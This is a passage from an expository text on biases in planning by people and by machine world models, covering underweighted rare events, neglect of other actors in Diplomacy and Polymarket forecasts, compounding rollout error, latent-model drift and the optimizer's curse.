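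Extra rollouts don't help if the world model never learned about the event. If an event occurs in one episode in a hundred, a set of 100 recorded episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. A model trained only on a set without an example may give the event zero probability, and then even a million rollouts will not include it.

### People who sample for themselves

People who learn the odds by trying things out tend to give rare events too little weight when they choose. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, and each click on a button drew one outcome from the gamble behind it. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble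 to play for real money.

Each student faced three of the six problems below. The last two columns give the percentage who chose gamble A. A gamble with a stated probability pays the stated amount with that probability and 0 otherwise.

| Gamble A | Gamble B | Rare outcome | After reading | After sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for certain | 0 | 36 | 88 |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 4 | 64 | 44 |
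| −3 for certain | −32 with probability 0.1 | −32 | 64 | 28 |
| −3 for certain | −4 with probability 0.8 | 0 | 28 | 56 |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for certain | 32 | 48 | 20 |
| 32 with probability 0.025 | 3 with probability 0.25 | 32 | 64 | 12 |

In all six problems, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who sampled, though one of the differences (64 versus 44 per cent) was not statistically significant. For example, when the rare outcome was a loss of 32 points, most readers gave up 3 points to avoid the risk, while most samplers took it.

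The median student in the sampling group drew only 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each gamble. As a result, 78 per cent of the group saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem that offered 32 points one time in ten, 18 of 25 students never saw the 32.

Small samples understate rare events more often than they overstate them. Hertwig and colleagues consider 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a one-in-ten outcome. About 285 of them would see that outcome exactly twice, as expected, while 323 would see it more often and 392 less often. The students in their study chose a gamble with a rare gain 58 per cent of the time if they had seen the gain at least as often as expected, but only 23 per cent of the time if they had seen it less often.

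It is debatable whether underweighting rare events is a psychological bias. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who argued that people may weigh what they saw correctly but have seen too little. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which analysed more than 70,000 choices, supports much of this objection. It found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference in choices between people who read the odds and people who learned them by sampling. Some difference remained even when there was almost no sampling error, so people also seem to weigh probabilities differently after sampling, at least when one option is safe and the other risky.

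The students sampled real outcomes and planners sample imagined ones, so the finding applies to planning to the extent that people imagine outcomes by recalling what has happened to them. Its main cause affects any planner that relies on a few samples, human or not, because a small sample usually underrepresents rare events.

### Why disasters come to mind

People also make the opposite error and overestimate the chance of rare, extreme events, such as terrorist attacks. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that this can be a sensible way to plan when time is short. In one example, Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver, they assign a value of 1 to surviving, for the thrill, and minus one billion to dying. A person who simulated outcomes in proportion to their probabilities would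 need 51 samples to refuse the game at least 99.99 per cent of the time. To have even a 50 per cent chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal crash without a helmet, that person would need almost 700,000 samples.

Lieder and colleagues propose that people use utility-weighted sampling, which simulates an outcome more often when more depends on it. To choose between two options, the planner draws each possible outcome *o* with probability

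q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u₁(o) − u₂(o)|

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, and u₁(o) and u₂(o) are the values of the two options if it happens. In the earlier example, the risky plan beats the safe one by 5 with probability 0.99 and falls short of it by 2,005 with probability 0.01. The weights are therefore 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 and 0.01 × 2,005 = 20.05. The loss makes up 20.05/25, or 80 per cent, of the simulated outcomes, although it happens only 1 per cent of the time.

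The planner then counts how often each option came out ahead and picks the one that did so most often. It doesn't add up the gains and losses, because the sampling already accounts for their size. With five samples, this rule picks the safe plan 94 per cent of the time, whereas five ordinary rollouts would include the loss only 5 per cent of the time.

If memory works this way, people should overestimate how common extreme events are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate it (a rank correlation of 0.46). Their average estimate was about 160 times too high for murder and ten times too high for suicide, but slightly too low for headaches.

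This result fits the theory but has other possible explanations. Murder is much rarer than headaches, and people tend to overestimate rare events of any kind. Murder also gets more news coverage. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which people remembered extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones, which is better evidence that extremity itself matters.

Utility-weighted sampling can only favour outcomes that the planner already knows about. For example, a student who never drew the 32 had no memory of it, and so could not recall it too often. The method is a form of importance sampling, which engineers also use to find rare failures in tests.

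### Stopping at a large loss

Even after a planner has thought of a loss, it may prune the branch there, as described earlier. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) measured this tendency in 46 volunteers, who moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. From any given box, each key always led to the same next box and won or lost the same amount. The task was to plan the sequence of two to eight moves that would earn the most in total.

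The largest gain was 140 for everyone, while the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. When the largest loss was 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided it, so people could ignore everything beyond the loss and still find a best route. In the other groups, the best route sometimes went through the loss to reach a bigger gain. For example, if a gain of 140 follows a loss of 70, the two moves are worth 70 together, but someone who stops thinking at the loss values them at −70.

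Huys and colleagues compared several models of how the volunteers made their choices. A model in which they always looked ahead to the end predicted 77 per cent of choices. The best model, which included pruning and a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before, predicted 91 per cent. In this model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves. This tendency was about as strong in the groups where it cost them money as in the group where it didn't.

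Dislike of losses doesn't fully explain the pruning. The volunteers treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained when the model allowed for that. They also often accepted a large loss at the start of a short sequence, and avoided the same loss more when it came later in a longer one.

These human findings fit together if each concerns a different part of planning. Someone who has ridden a motorcycle a few dozen times has probably never crashed, so they have no crash of their own to recall when they imagine a ride. If a friend then has a serious accident, a crash may come to mind more often than its probability warrants. The rider may also stop at imagining the crash and not work out how much a helmet or a slower route would reduce the harm. This account is an inference, because the experiments tested these effects separately and in different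 people. It also doesn't explain why readers and samplers still differed in the meta-analysis when sampling error was almost eliminated.

### Rare branches in machine planners

A program that samples a few rollouts has the same problem as the students with the buttons. WebDreamer, the web planner described earlier, simulates each action three times. Even if its simulator gave a one-in-a-hundred event the right probability, all three simulations would miss it 97 per cent of the time.

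Some world models return only the most likely outcome instead of sampling, so they leave out common events as well as rare ones. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which independently goes smoothly with probability 0.9. The most likely sequence is the one in which every step goes smoothly, although its probability is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A model that returns this sequence shows no problems, but at least one occurs about two times in three.

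Other models predict an average, which gives the right answer if they average returns but can mislead if they average situations. The person catching the nine o'clock train had ten minutes to spare. If the bus is on time 95 per cent of the time and an hour late otherwise, its average delay is three minutes. A planner that uses this average predicts that the person will always catch the train with seven minutes to spare, and so leaves out the one time in twenty when they miss it.

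Tree search can miss rare events in a different way. As Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of an action by averaging the returns of many simulated sequences. It divides these sequences between promising and unexplored branches, so a branch that looks poor early on may get only a few. The search is then likely to miss a rare gain that would have made the branch worthwhile. It also misses any loss beyond the last simulated step, unless its estimate of the final situation accounts for it. Huys and colleagues found that people prune sequences at a large loss, but the program has no built-in tendency to do this.

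In language models, the method of choosing words (called decoding) can remove unlikely events that the model itself considers possible. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose one token decides whether a predicted payment succeeds or fails, and the model gives failure a probability of 0.01. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so failure never appears, however often the planner repeats the simulation. Many systems instead sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, and the chance of failure falls to

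0.01² / (0.01² + 0.99²) ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can remove the failure altogether.

All these figures are calculated from how the methods work, not observed failure rates. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured a related error in forecasts for Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. They gave the language model GPT-6-Luna all the recorded trades in a 24-hour period and asked it to predict price changes over that period. It predicted no change in 45.4 per cent of cases, but the price stayed the same in only 3.6 per cent.

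Decoding alone can't explain this error, because the model's stated probabilities of no change were too high. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) seems to correct it. After Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on recorded trades, its probabilities of no change matched the observed frequencies over five minutes, an hour and a day.

### Competitors who had the same idea

Simulations can also leave out other people's actions, which are seldom rare events. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this with a business game in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players decided at the same time, without talking, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of successful firms. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the number of entrants exceeded the market's capacity by five, their combined profit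 was zero.

Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, decided it in others. More people entered in the skill rounds. The effect was strongest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings. These players seem to have judged themselves good at trivia without taking into account that the others had volunteered for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

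The players also forecast how many others would enter, and many entered even when their forecasts implied that the average entrant would lose money. They knew they had competitors but underestimated how good those competitors were relative to themselves.

Other researchers suggest that people may enter even without being overconfident, because they like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent. Later experiments found too many entrants when the test was easy and too few when it was hard. This pattern suggests the egocentrism described earlier, as if players forgot that an easy test is easy for everyone. General optimism wouldn't explain why they stayed out when the test was hard.

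### Predicting a board without the other players' orders

Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can predict what other actors will do, using the board game Diplomacy. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and the game carries out all the orders together. The rules then determine the next board exactly, so the only uncertainty about it comes from the other players' orders. The probability of a given next board after a player's own orders is

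P(board | own orders) = Σ P(others' orders | own orders) × P(board | all orders)

where the sum runs over every set of orders the others might give, and all the probabilities also depend on the game so far. A world model has to learn both how the others play and how the rules work.

To separate these two skills, the researchers gave the models a board in text form and asked them to predict the next one. The models received either every player's orders or only one player's. The data came from games between people who couldn't negotiate. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples, split evenly between the two conditions, and tested it on 1,000 turns from other games. It predicted the whole board correctly 65.1 per cent of the time when it had all the orders, but only 20.8 per cent of the time when the other players' orders were hidden.

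The fall was steepest in movement turns, where the players' orders can interfere with one another. Accuracy there fell from 30.8 to 1.8 per cent. The trained model did no better than a simple rule, which was to carry out the player's own orders and assume that everyone else does nothing. That rule got 1.9 per cent of the movement turns right.

More training data mostly helped the model learn the rules of the game. With 320,000 examples, its accuracy rose to 93.8 per cent when it was given every player's orders, but only to 24.4 per cent when it was given one player's. Giving the fine-tuned models several earlier turns of the game made little difference. In a separate set of games where players could negotiate, adding a player's messages didn't improve the fine-tuned model's board predictions either.

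Much of the fall from 65.1 to 20.8 per cent may reflect real uncertainty about what other players will do, so it doesn't prove that the model neglects them. People's orders are hard to predict, and a single misplaced unit makes the whole board wrong. A model that predicted each of 15 independent orders with 80 per cent accuracy would get all of them right only 3.5 per cent of the time. Ni and colleagues also used DipNet, a program trained on far more human games, to predict the other players' orders, and the game's rules engine to work out the resulting board. This combination got only 24.7 per cent of boards right.

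In Polymarket, the effect of hiding other people's actions depended on who was moving the price. Knowing everyone else's trades raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy by about 22 points when the trader in question did nothing, but by only about one point when the trader placed a large order. A test in which the agent causes most of what happens can therefore overstate how well a model would do where others matter more.

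### Plans that work only inside the model

A forecast can be uncertain without being optimistic. To test for optimism, Ni and colleagues had an agent play Diplomacy from 500 starting boards, both under the real rules and in the language model's simulation. DipNet chose the agent's orders in both cases. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten turns as at the start. The researchers then replayed the orders from the simulation in a real game, where the opponents responded to the real board.

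| How the agent played | Model had only the agent's orders | Model had everyone's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 55.6% |
| Same orders replayed in the real game | 42.2% | 50.6% |
| Directly in the real game | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Optimism explains only part of the fall from 82.8 to 42.2 per cent. Inside the model, the agent could respond to each predicted board, but in the replay it had to follow a fixed list of orders. Some of these no longer fitted the real situation, and the game ignored any that were illegal. A better comparison is between 82.8 per cent and the 65.0 per cent the agent achieved when it could respond to the real board. The same program chose the agent's orders in both cases, so the model overstated the agent's chances by about 18 points.

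This optimism disappeared when the researchers used DipNet to supply every player's orders inside the model. The simulated success rate was then 55.6 per cent, below the real rate, partly because unusable predicted boards counted as failures. The optimism therefore seems to come from how the model fills in the other players' moves rather than from a success prior, which should have raised the agent's results in both conditions.

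The model was trained on games between people, but its opponents were copies of DipNet, which always gives the same orders on the same board. An accurate model of DipNet could have predicted those orders exactly, so real uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the model's errors in this test. The result may not apply to human opponents or to programs that learn during play.

The players in Camerer and Lovallo's game also underestimated their opponents, but probably for a different reason. They knew that the ranking depended on skill and could work out why the others had come, yet they didn't use this knowledge properly. The language model couldn't predict its opponents' orders, and giving it those orders removed its optimism. People who already have the relevant facts may instead need a reminder to use them.

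Poor predictions about other players can also distort a comparison between plans. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders and asked the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict the next board again. In cases where the change made no difference to the real board, the model still predicted a different one 59.6 per cent of the time when the other players' orders were hidden, and 29.4 per cent of the time when it was given them. With the orders hidden, it may have predicted different moves for the other players each time, although they couldn't have seen the changed orders. A planner that compares two plans this way may prefer one because the model happened to predict weaker moves by the opponents. Using the same predicted orders for the opponents in both plans would remove this error, though those orders could still be wrong.

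Such errors matter more as the planner considers more options. In another test, the agent proposed several sets of orders at each movement turn and picked the one with the best predicted board. A version of the smaller Qwen model, trained on 320,000 examples, made the predictions. When the model had the opponents' real orders, the agent gained more supply centres as it considered more candidates, and with ten it did nearly as well as if it had compared them using the game's own rules engine. When the model had only the agent's orders, the predicted gain kept rising up to 32 candidates, but the real gain did not. The selection effect would produce this result, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the model greatly overrates.

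An optimistic simulator can still be useful for training. Ni and colleagues trained policies to copy the agent's orders from successful games, some real and some simulated with the opponents' orders hidden. Policies trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5 per cent of test games, and those trained on 1,000 simulated games in 43.0 per cent. Training on both sets raised the figure to 53.5 per cent, almost the same as the 54.0 per cent from 2,000 real games. Each figure comes from only 200 test games, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Copying orders may be less sensitive to the simulator's optimism, because the policy learns what a competent program did on each board and never uses the model's forecast of whether it would win.

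## How errors grow along an imagined sequence

A rollout can go wrong even when the world model leaves nothing out, because the model predicts each step from its own previous prediction.

### How a small error compounds

Suppose a robot pushes a ball across a table, and its world model can predict the result of a single push to within 1 cm. The model predicts the second push from the slightly wrong position it predicted for the first, so the first error carries over and the second prediction adds up to another centimetre. Engineers call this compounding error.

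How much a wrong starting point matters depends on the physics. Let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two starting points. In a bowl, two balls released at different places both settle towards the bottom, so K is below 1. On a flat table K is about 1. If the ball bounces off round posts, a small difference grows with every bounce, and K is above 1. If Δ is the largest error the model can make in one step, the error after *n* steps satisfies

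δ(n) ≤ K × δ(n − 1) + Δ

and applying this repeatedly from the first step gives

δ(n) ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for worlds that involve chance, where the error is a distance between two probability distributions. The K in their bound is the model's own factor or the real world's, whichever is smaller. For a one-step error of 1 cm, the bound in centimetres is:

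| K | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 26 | 1,182 |

All three models are equally accurate over one step, but after 30 steps one of them may be almost 12 metres off. These are worst cases, in which every error is in the same direction. If K is 1 and the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error after 30 steps is about √30 cm, or 5.5 cm. A consistent error of 1 cm per step adds up to 30 cm. A bias too small to notice in a one-step test can therefore cause most of the error in a long rollout.

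The bound also assumes that the one-step error never exceeds Δ, whatever state the model starts from. A model trained only on real situations may violate this assumption in a rollout, where its inputs are its own predictions. If those predictions are unlike anything in its training data, each step may be less accurate than the one before.

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) measured this growth in a simple simulated system, where an adjustable parameter, ρ, determines whether a disturbance dies away (ρ below 1) or grows (ρ above 1). When ρ was well below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose much faster as ρ approached 1, and above 1 it grew too quickly to plot. The type of model and its training details mattered less than the system it had to predict. Compounding is therefore a much more serious problem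 when predicting an unstable system, such as a robot balancing a pole, than a stable one, such as a ball in a bowl.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three common ways to limit the damage from model errors, all of which have drawbacks: short rollouts, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and latent representations, which are compressed codes that a network learns to use in place of raw images.

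### Why longer rollouts can still work better

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports that a planner using V-JEPA 2.1 did better with long rollouts than with short ones on the paper's sixteen simulated robot tasks, although compounding errors should favor short rollouts. The planner received a picture of the finished task. It sampled 100 sequences of actions, had the model predict where each would lead, and scored each by how close any of its predicted states came to the picture. It then sampled new sequences around the ten best. After three such rounds, it took the first action and planned again.

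After the first real image, the robot either relied on its own predictions or replanned from a new observation at every step. The table gives the share of 320 episodes in which it finished the task.

| Rollout length | Predictions only | Replanning from observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

The longer rollouts needed six times as much computation. When the researchers cut the number of candidate sequences to make up for this, the planner with observations still succeeded 47 per cent of the time.

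The short rollouts did badly because they ended long before the goal. Even an expert needed at least 16 steps, so a five-step rollout rarely came near the final picture. The planner could only prefer actions that made the scene look more like that picture, and good actions don't always do that. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the goal position to grasp an object. In a drawer-closing task with a target twenty steps ahead, five-step rollouts ranked the expert's actions below about 75 per cent of random ones, while twenty-step rollouts ranked them above all the random ones.

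More accurate predictions would not have solved this problem. The researchers replaced the world model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, and kept the rollouts at five steps. Success still fell from 92 per cent with the target five steps ahead to 41 per cent with it twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40 per cent.

Longer rollouts also made plans easier to tell apart. In another test, the model predicted the results of the actions a robot had taken and of fifteen random alternatives. The prediction for the robot's actual actions came closest to what had happened 60 per cent of the time after two steps, 81 per cent after five and 98 per cent after twenty. The errors probably grew over those steps, but the differences between the outcomes must have grown faster. Telling outcomes apart is enough for a planner that only has to choose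 between actions.

Compounding errors limited how fine a distinction the model could make. Over thirty steps, it scored 6.5 per cent of moderately altered versions of an expert's actions above the originals, and 22 per cent when the alterations were smaller. Compounding errors also reduced the benefit of looking further ahead. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, lengthening the rollout from five steps to twenty, with the same amount of computation, raised success from 17 to 29 per cent with the learned model and from 4 to 46 per cent with the simulator. Some of that gap may exist because the two planners measured distance to the target differently.

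In one task, closing a door, success fell from 85 to 35 per cent with the longer rollout when the planner relied only on predictions. An expert closes the door in fewer than thirty steps, so the rollout's extra steps probably added error without bringing the goal any closer.

### What replanning corrects

A new observation removes the accumulated error from the planner's picture of the current situation. The next rollout starts from the real state, so its error begins again at Δ. Someone who looks down the road at 8:35 and sees no bus corrects their picture in the same way. But an observation doesn't make the rest of the new rollout more accurate, and it doesn't help a planner that stops looking too soon. This explains why feedback raised success by only 7 points for five-step rollouts and 16 points for thirty-step rollouts.

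For five-step rollouts with regular observations, adding subgoals five steps ahead raised the success rate from 30 to 76 per cent. The subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot would not have for a new task.

With subgoals, the planner also succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on four tasks similar to those in its training data, even when it received a new observation only every ten steps. It failed when it received one only every 25 steps.

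### Rollouts that return to familiar states

An agent that can't observe its surroundings often could at least stop relying on a rollout once the model's uncertainty becomes high. Engineers commonly estimate this uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the networks had plenty of training data and differ where they had little. In models that predict physical states, such as joint angles and speeds, this disagreement is a useful warning that a rollout has become inaccurate.

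In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether the warning also works for latent states. They used the recurrent state-space model from the Dreamer agents, which compresses camera images into a code made up of a running memory and a random draw that represents the model's uncertainty. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated control tasks, with a million steps of experience each time. The tasks were swinging a pole upright on a cart, making two different bodies run, and making a third hop. They also added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

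For each trained model, the researchers took the ten starting states on which the ensemble agreed most and the ten on which it disagreed most. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, with the agent's policy choosing the actions. An extra network translated the latent states into body positions, so the researchers could run the same actions in the simulator and measure how far the predicted body positions were from the real ones.

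The position error grew along the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement within the ensemble did not. It stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it was high at first but quickly fell to the same level while the error kept growing. Part of the measured error could come from the network that translated the codes into positions. However, the same network gave accurate positions from familiar starts when the model received a real observation at each step, so translation is unlikely to explain the growth.

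Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts drift back towards states common in its training data. This drift would prevent the warning. Suppose, for example, that a robot is 10 units away from its usual posture and falling, so that the real distance grows by 10 per cent a step, while the distance in the model's rollout halves at every step.

| Step | Real distance from usual posture | Predicted distance | Error |
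|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.3 | 15.8 |

By step 5 the real robot is far from its usual posture, but the predicted robot has almost returned to it. That posture appears thousands of times in the ensemble's training data, so its members' predictions of the next step agree, and they are probably right for a robot in that posture. The error arose in earlier steps, and the ensemble's disagreement at step 5 does not measure it.

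The example also shows why a steady rollout can mislead. A model whose predictions from different states converge has a K below 1 in the formula for compounding error, so its errors should level off, but at a low value only if the one-step error Δ is small everywhere. A model that predicts recovery from a fall makes a large error in one step.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicted the physical state of a similar running body. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became wildly unstable, and both their error and the disagreement among the ensemble's members rose. The predictions were useless, but the rise in disagreement made this detectable. The evidence for drift in the latent model is weaker than the evidence that disagreement fails to track error. The evidence for drift comes mostly from two-dimensional plots of how latent states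 move, using the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues describe these results as observations, not firm findings.

### Why the drift looks like optimism

The latent model also overestimated reward, on average, when its rollouts relied on predictions alone. Berger and colleagues compared predicted rewards with those the same actions earned in the simulator, starting from 1,000 random states for each trained model. Predictions were accurate when the model started from a fresh observation at each step.

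They attribute this to the training data. As an agent improves, it spends more time running or hopping well, so the states most common in the data are also the most rewarding. An imagined rollout that should end in a fall drifts back to a steady run and is assigned the reward for running. Unlike a success prior, which predicts success whatever the action, this error may need several steps to develop.

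If this explanation is right, the direction of the error depends on the training data. A model trained mostly on recordings of a clumsy agent should drift towards falls and predict too little reward. Training the same model on recordings of good and bad agents would test this.

Since Dreamer trains its policy on such rollouts, the policy may also get credit for recoveries that would never happen.

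### When uncertainty does track error

Hansen and Wang (2026) were more hopeful in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model similar to Dreamer 4 on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signs of bad predictions: how much the predicted next state varied when the model generated it several times from different random noise, how much a predicted state changed when the model turned it into an image and back into a code, and how unsettled the prediction remained while the model was still refining it. Across 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each sign had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality, meaning that stronger signs tended to accompany worse predictions.

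The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Hansen and Wang compared sequences and found that the signs identify those the model predicts badly. Berger and colleagues followed the uncertainty within a rollout and found that it doesn't rise with the error. A sign could identify difficult scenes without tracking how the error grows within a rollout. The studies also used different models and rollout lengths, and Hansen and Wang corrected their signs for the amount of movement in the scene.

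Hansen and Wang saw their model's predictions turn into something familiar, sometimes before any rollout had begun. Given a maze it had never seen, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so any plan would start from the wrong map. In the video game Pong, the model sometimes predicted that the ball would jump back into play after a point.

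They attribute such failures to gaps in the training data. On ten new tasks, the model's predicted frames were less accurate than repeating the last real frame, but they became more accurate than that after further training that included 50 episodes of each task. Adding data that fills the gaps can thus remove much of the error, at least for a model of this size in simulated tasks.

### What people skip when they imagine

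People's simulations are often too sketchy to accumulate errors in this way. In *Prospection* (2007), the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reviewed why people mispredict how future events will make them feel. They argued that an imagined event keeps the essential features of the real one but drops the details, and that it is much shorter and tends to show the first moments. Someone who imagines a holiday may picture arriving at the beach, but not the queue at the airport or the fifth afternoon of rain. Few steps in such a simulation depend on earlier ones, so errors have little chance to grow, and the forecast goes wrong because it leaves out parts of the event.

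Predicting how objects will move is closer to what a robot's world model does. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in a video game but approximate and partly random. One model of this kind fitted people's judgements in five tasks and reproduced several of their illusions and biases. Randomness in each simulated step would make long predictions less certain, but would not by itself pull them towards familiar outcomes.

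Some human errors are hard to explain as noise. In an experiment by Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, people watched the start of a short animation in which a cannonball flies towards a falling sphere, which may land on grass or drop into a hole. People judged it more likely that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would land on the grass than that the sphere would land on the grass at all. The first outcome cannot be more likely than the second, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. If people had used the same simulations for both questions, and those simulations had included both objects, noise could not have produced these judgments.

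Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, proposed that people sometimes leave the cannonball out when the question doesn't mention it. If *s* is the probability that they include it, their answer to the question about the grass is

p(grass) = s × [p(hit) × p(grass | hit) + (1 − p(hit)) × p(grass | no hit)] + (1 − s) × p(grass | no hit)

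Suppose the cannonball has an 80 per cent chance of hitting the sphere. The sphere lands on the grass 90 per cent of the time if it is hit and 10 per cent of the time if the cannonball misses. The chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the overall chance of landing on the grass is 0.74. If people include the cannonball in their simulation only 87 per cent of the time, their average estimate of the overall chance drops to 0.66, which is below the 0.72 chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass.

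That figure of 87 per cent best fitted the answers of 60 people who judged fifteen such scenes. With it, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the size of the error across scenes. In the four scenes most like the original ones, people rated the combined event 9 points too high relative to the single one. Across all fifteen, they correctly rated it about 6 points lower. They also made the error in a few scenes where the formula predicted almost none, so partial simulation is probably not the only cause.

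Other evidence raises doubts about whether people simulate step by step. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people often lose track of which object is which and put physical events in the wrong order. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* acknowledges that rules could also produce many of the judgements that seem to come from simulation. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* treats the central issue as whether the brain repeatedly updates the imagined state of an object over short intervals. Errors can compound in people only if they make such repeated updates, because someone who jumps straight to an answer has no chain of predictions along which an error could grow.

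### Whether people drift in the same way

People who leave out the cannonball, like the latent model when it drifts, replace an unusual course of events with a simpler one. But their simulation is wrong from the first moment, and the omission can make an outcome seem either more or less likely. If the sphere starts above the grass on the side nearer the cannonball, people who ignore the cannonball overestimate the chance that the sphere will land there. Naming the cannonball in the question seems to be enough to make people include it, but Berger and colleagues suspect that the latent model drifts because of how it learns its codes, and that better estimates of uncertainty would therefore not remove the drift.

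Gilbert and Wilson noted that people often base their forecasts on unusual memories, because those come to mind most easily. A person who imagines missing a train, for example, may recall the worst time it happened. A latent model instead drifts towards states that were common in its training data.

The closest human parallel would be a person who starts from an unusual situation and gradually imagines it returning to normal. An experiment could show people a film of a skater losing balance, stop it, and ask them to predict the skater's posture at several later moments and rate their confidence each time. If the predicted skater recovered sooner than the real one, and confidence rose as the predictions became more ordinary, people would show the same pattern as the latent model. To test whether the cause was also the same, a second group could predict only the final posture. If the error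 comes from chaining predictions, the group that predicted every stage should be further off about the final posture. If both groups were equally wrong, they might be supplying the usual ending.

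## Choosing the plan that looks best: selection effects and exploited model errors

The biases described so far distort the forecast for a single plan. Choosing the plan with the best forecast adds an optimistic bias, even when none of the forecasts is biased.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a person can reach the station by two routes, and both take 30 minutes. The person's estimate for each route is off by four minutes and is equally likely to be too long or too short, so each estimate is right on average. The person takes the route with the shorter estimate. Three times in four, at least one estimate is 26 minutes, and the person expects a 26-minute journey. One time in four, both estimates are 34 minutes. The average expectation is

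0.75 × 26 + 0.25 × 34 = 28 minutes

so the journey takes two minutes longer than expected, on average, whichever route the person picks.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this selection effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it holds in general. Write V for the estimated value of an option and μ for its true value. Then

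V(chosen) − μ(chosen) ≥ V(chosen) − μ(best) ≥ V(best) − μ(best)

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right-hand inequality holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last expression averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more, whatever the distribution of the errors.

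Its size depends on the number of options. Suppose *n* options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If F(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all *n* are below x is F(x)ⁿ. With ten options, this equals one half when F(x) is 0.933, which is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. So half the time, the highest of ten estimates is too high by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The average overestimate is

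∫ x × n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ × f(x) dx

where f is the density of a single error. It comes to:

| Options compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If every plan is worth 50 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of ten plans appears to be worth about 65, and the best-looking of a hundred about 75, but the planner gets 50 in both cases.

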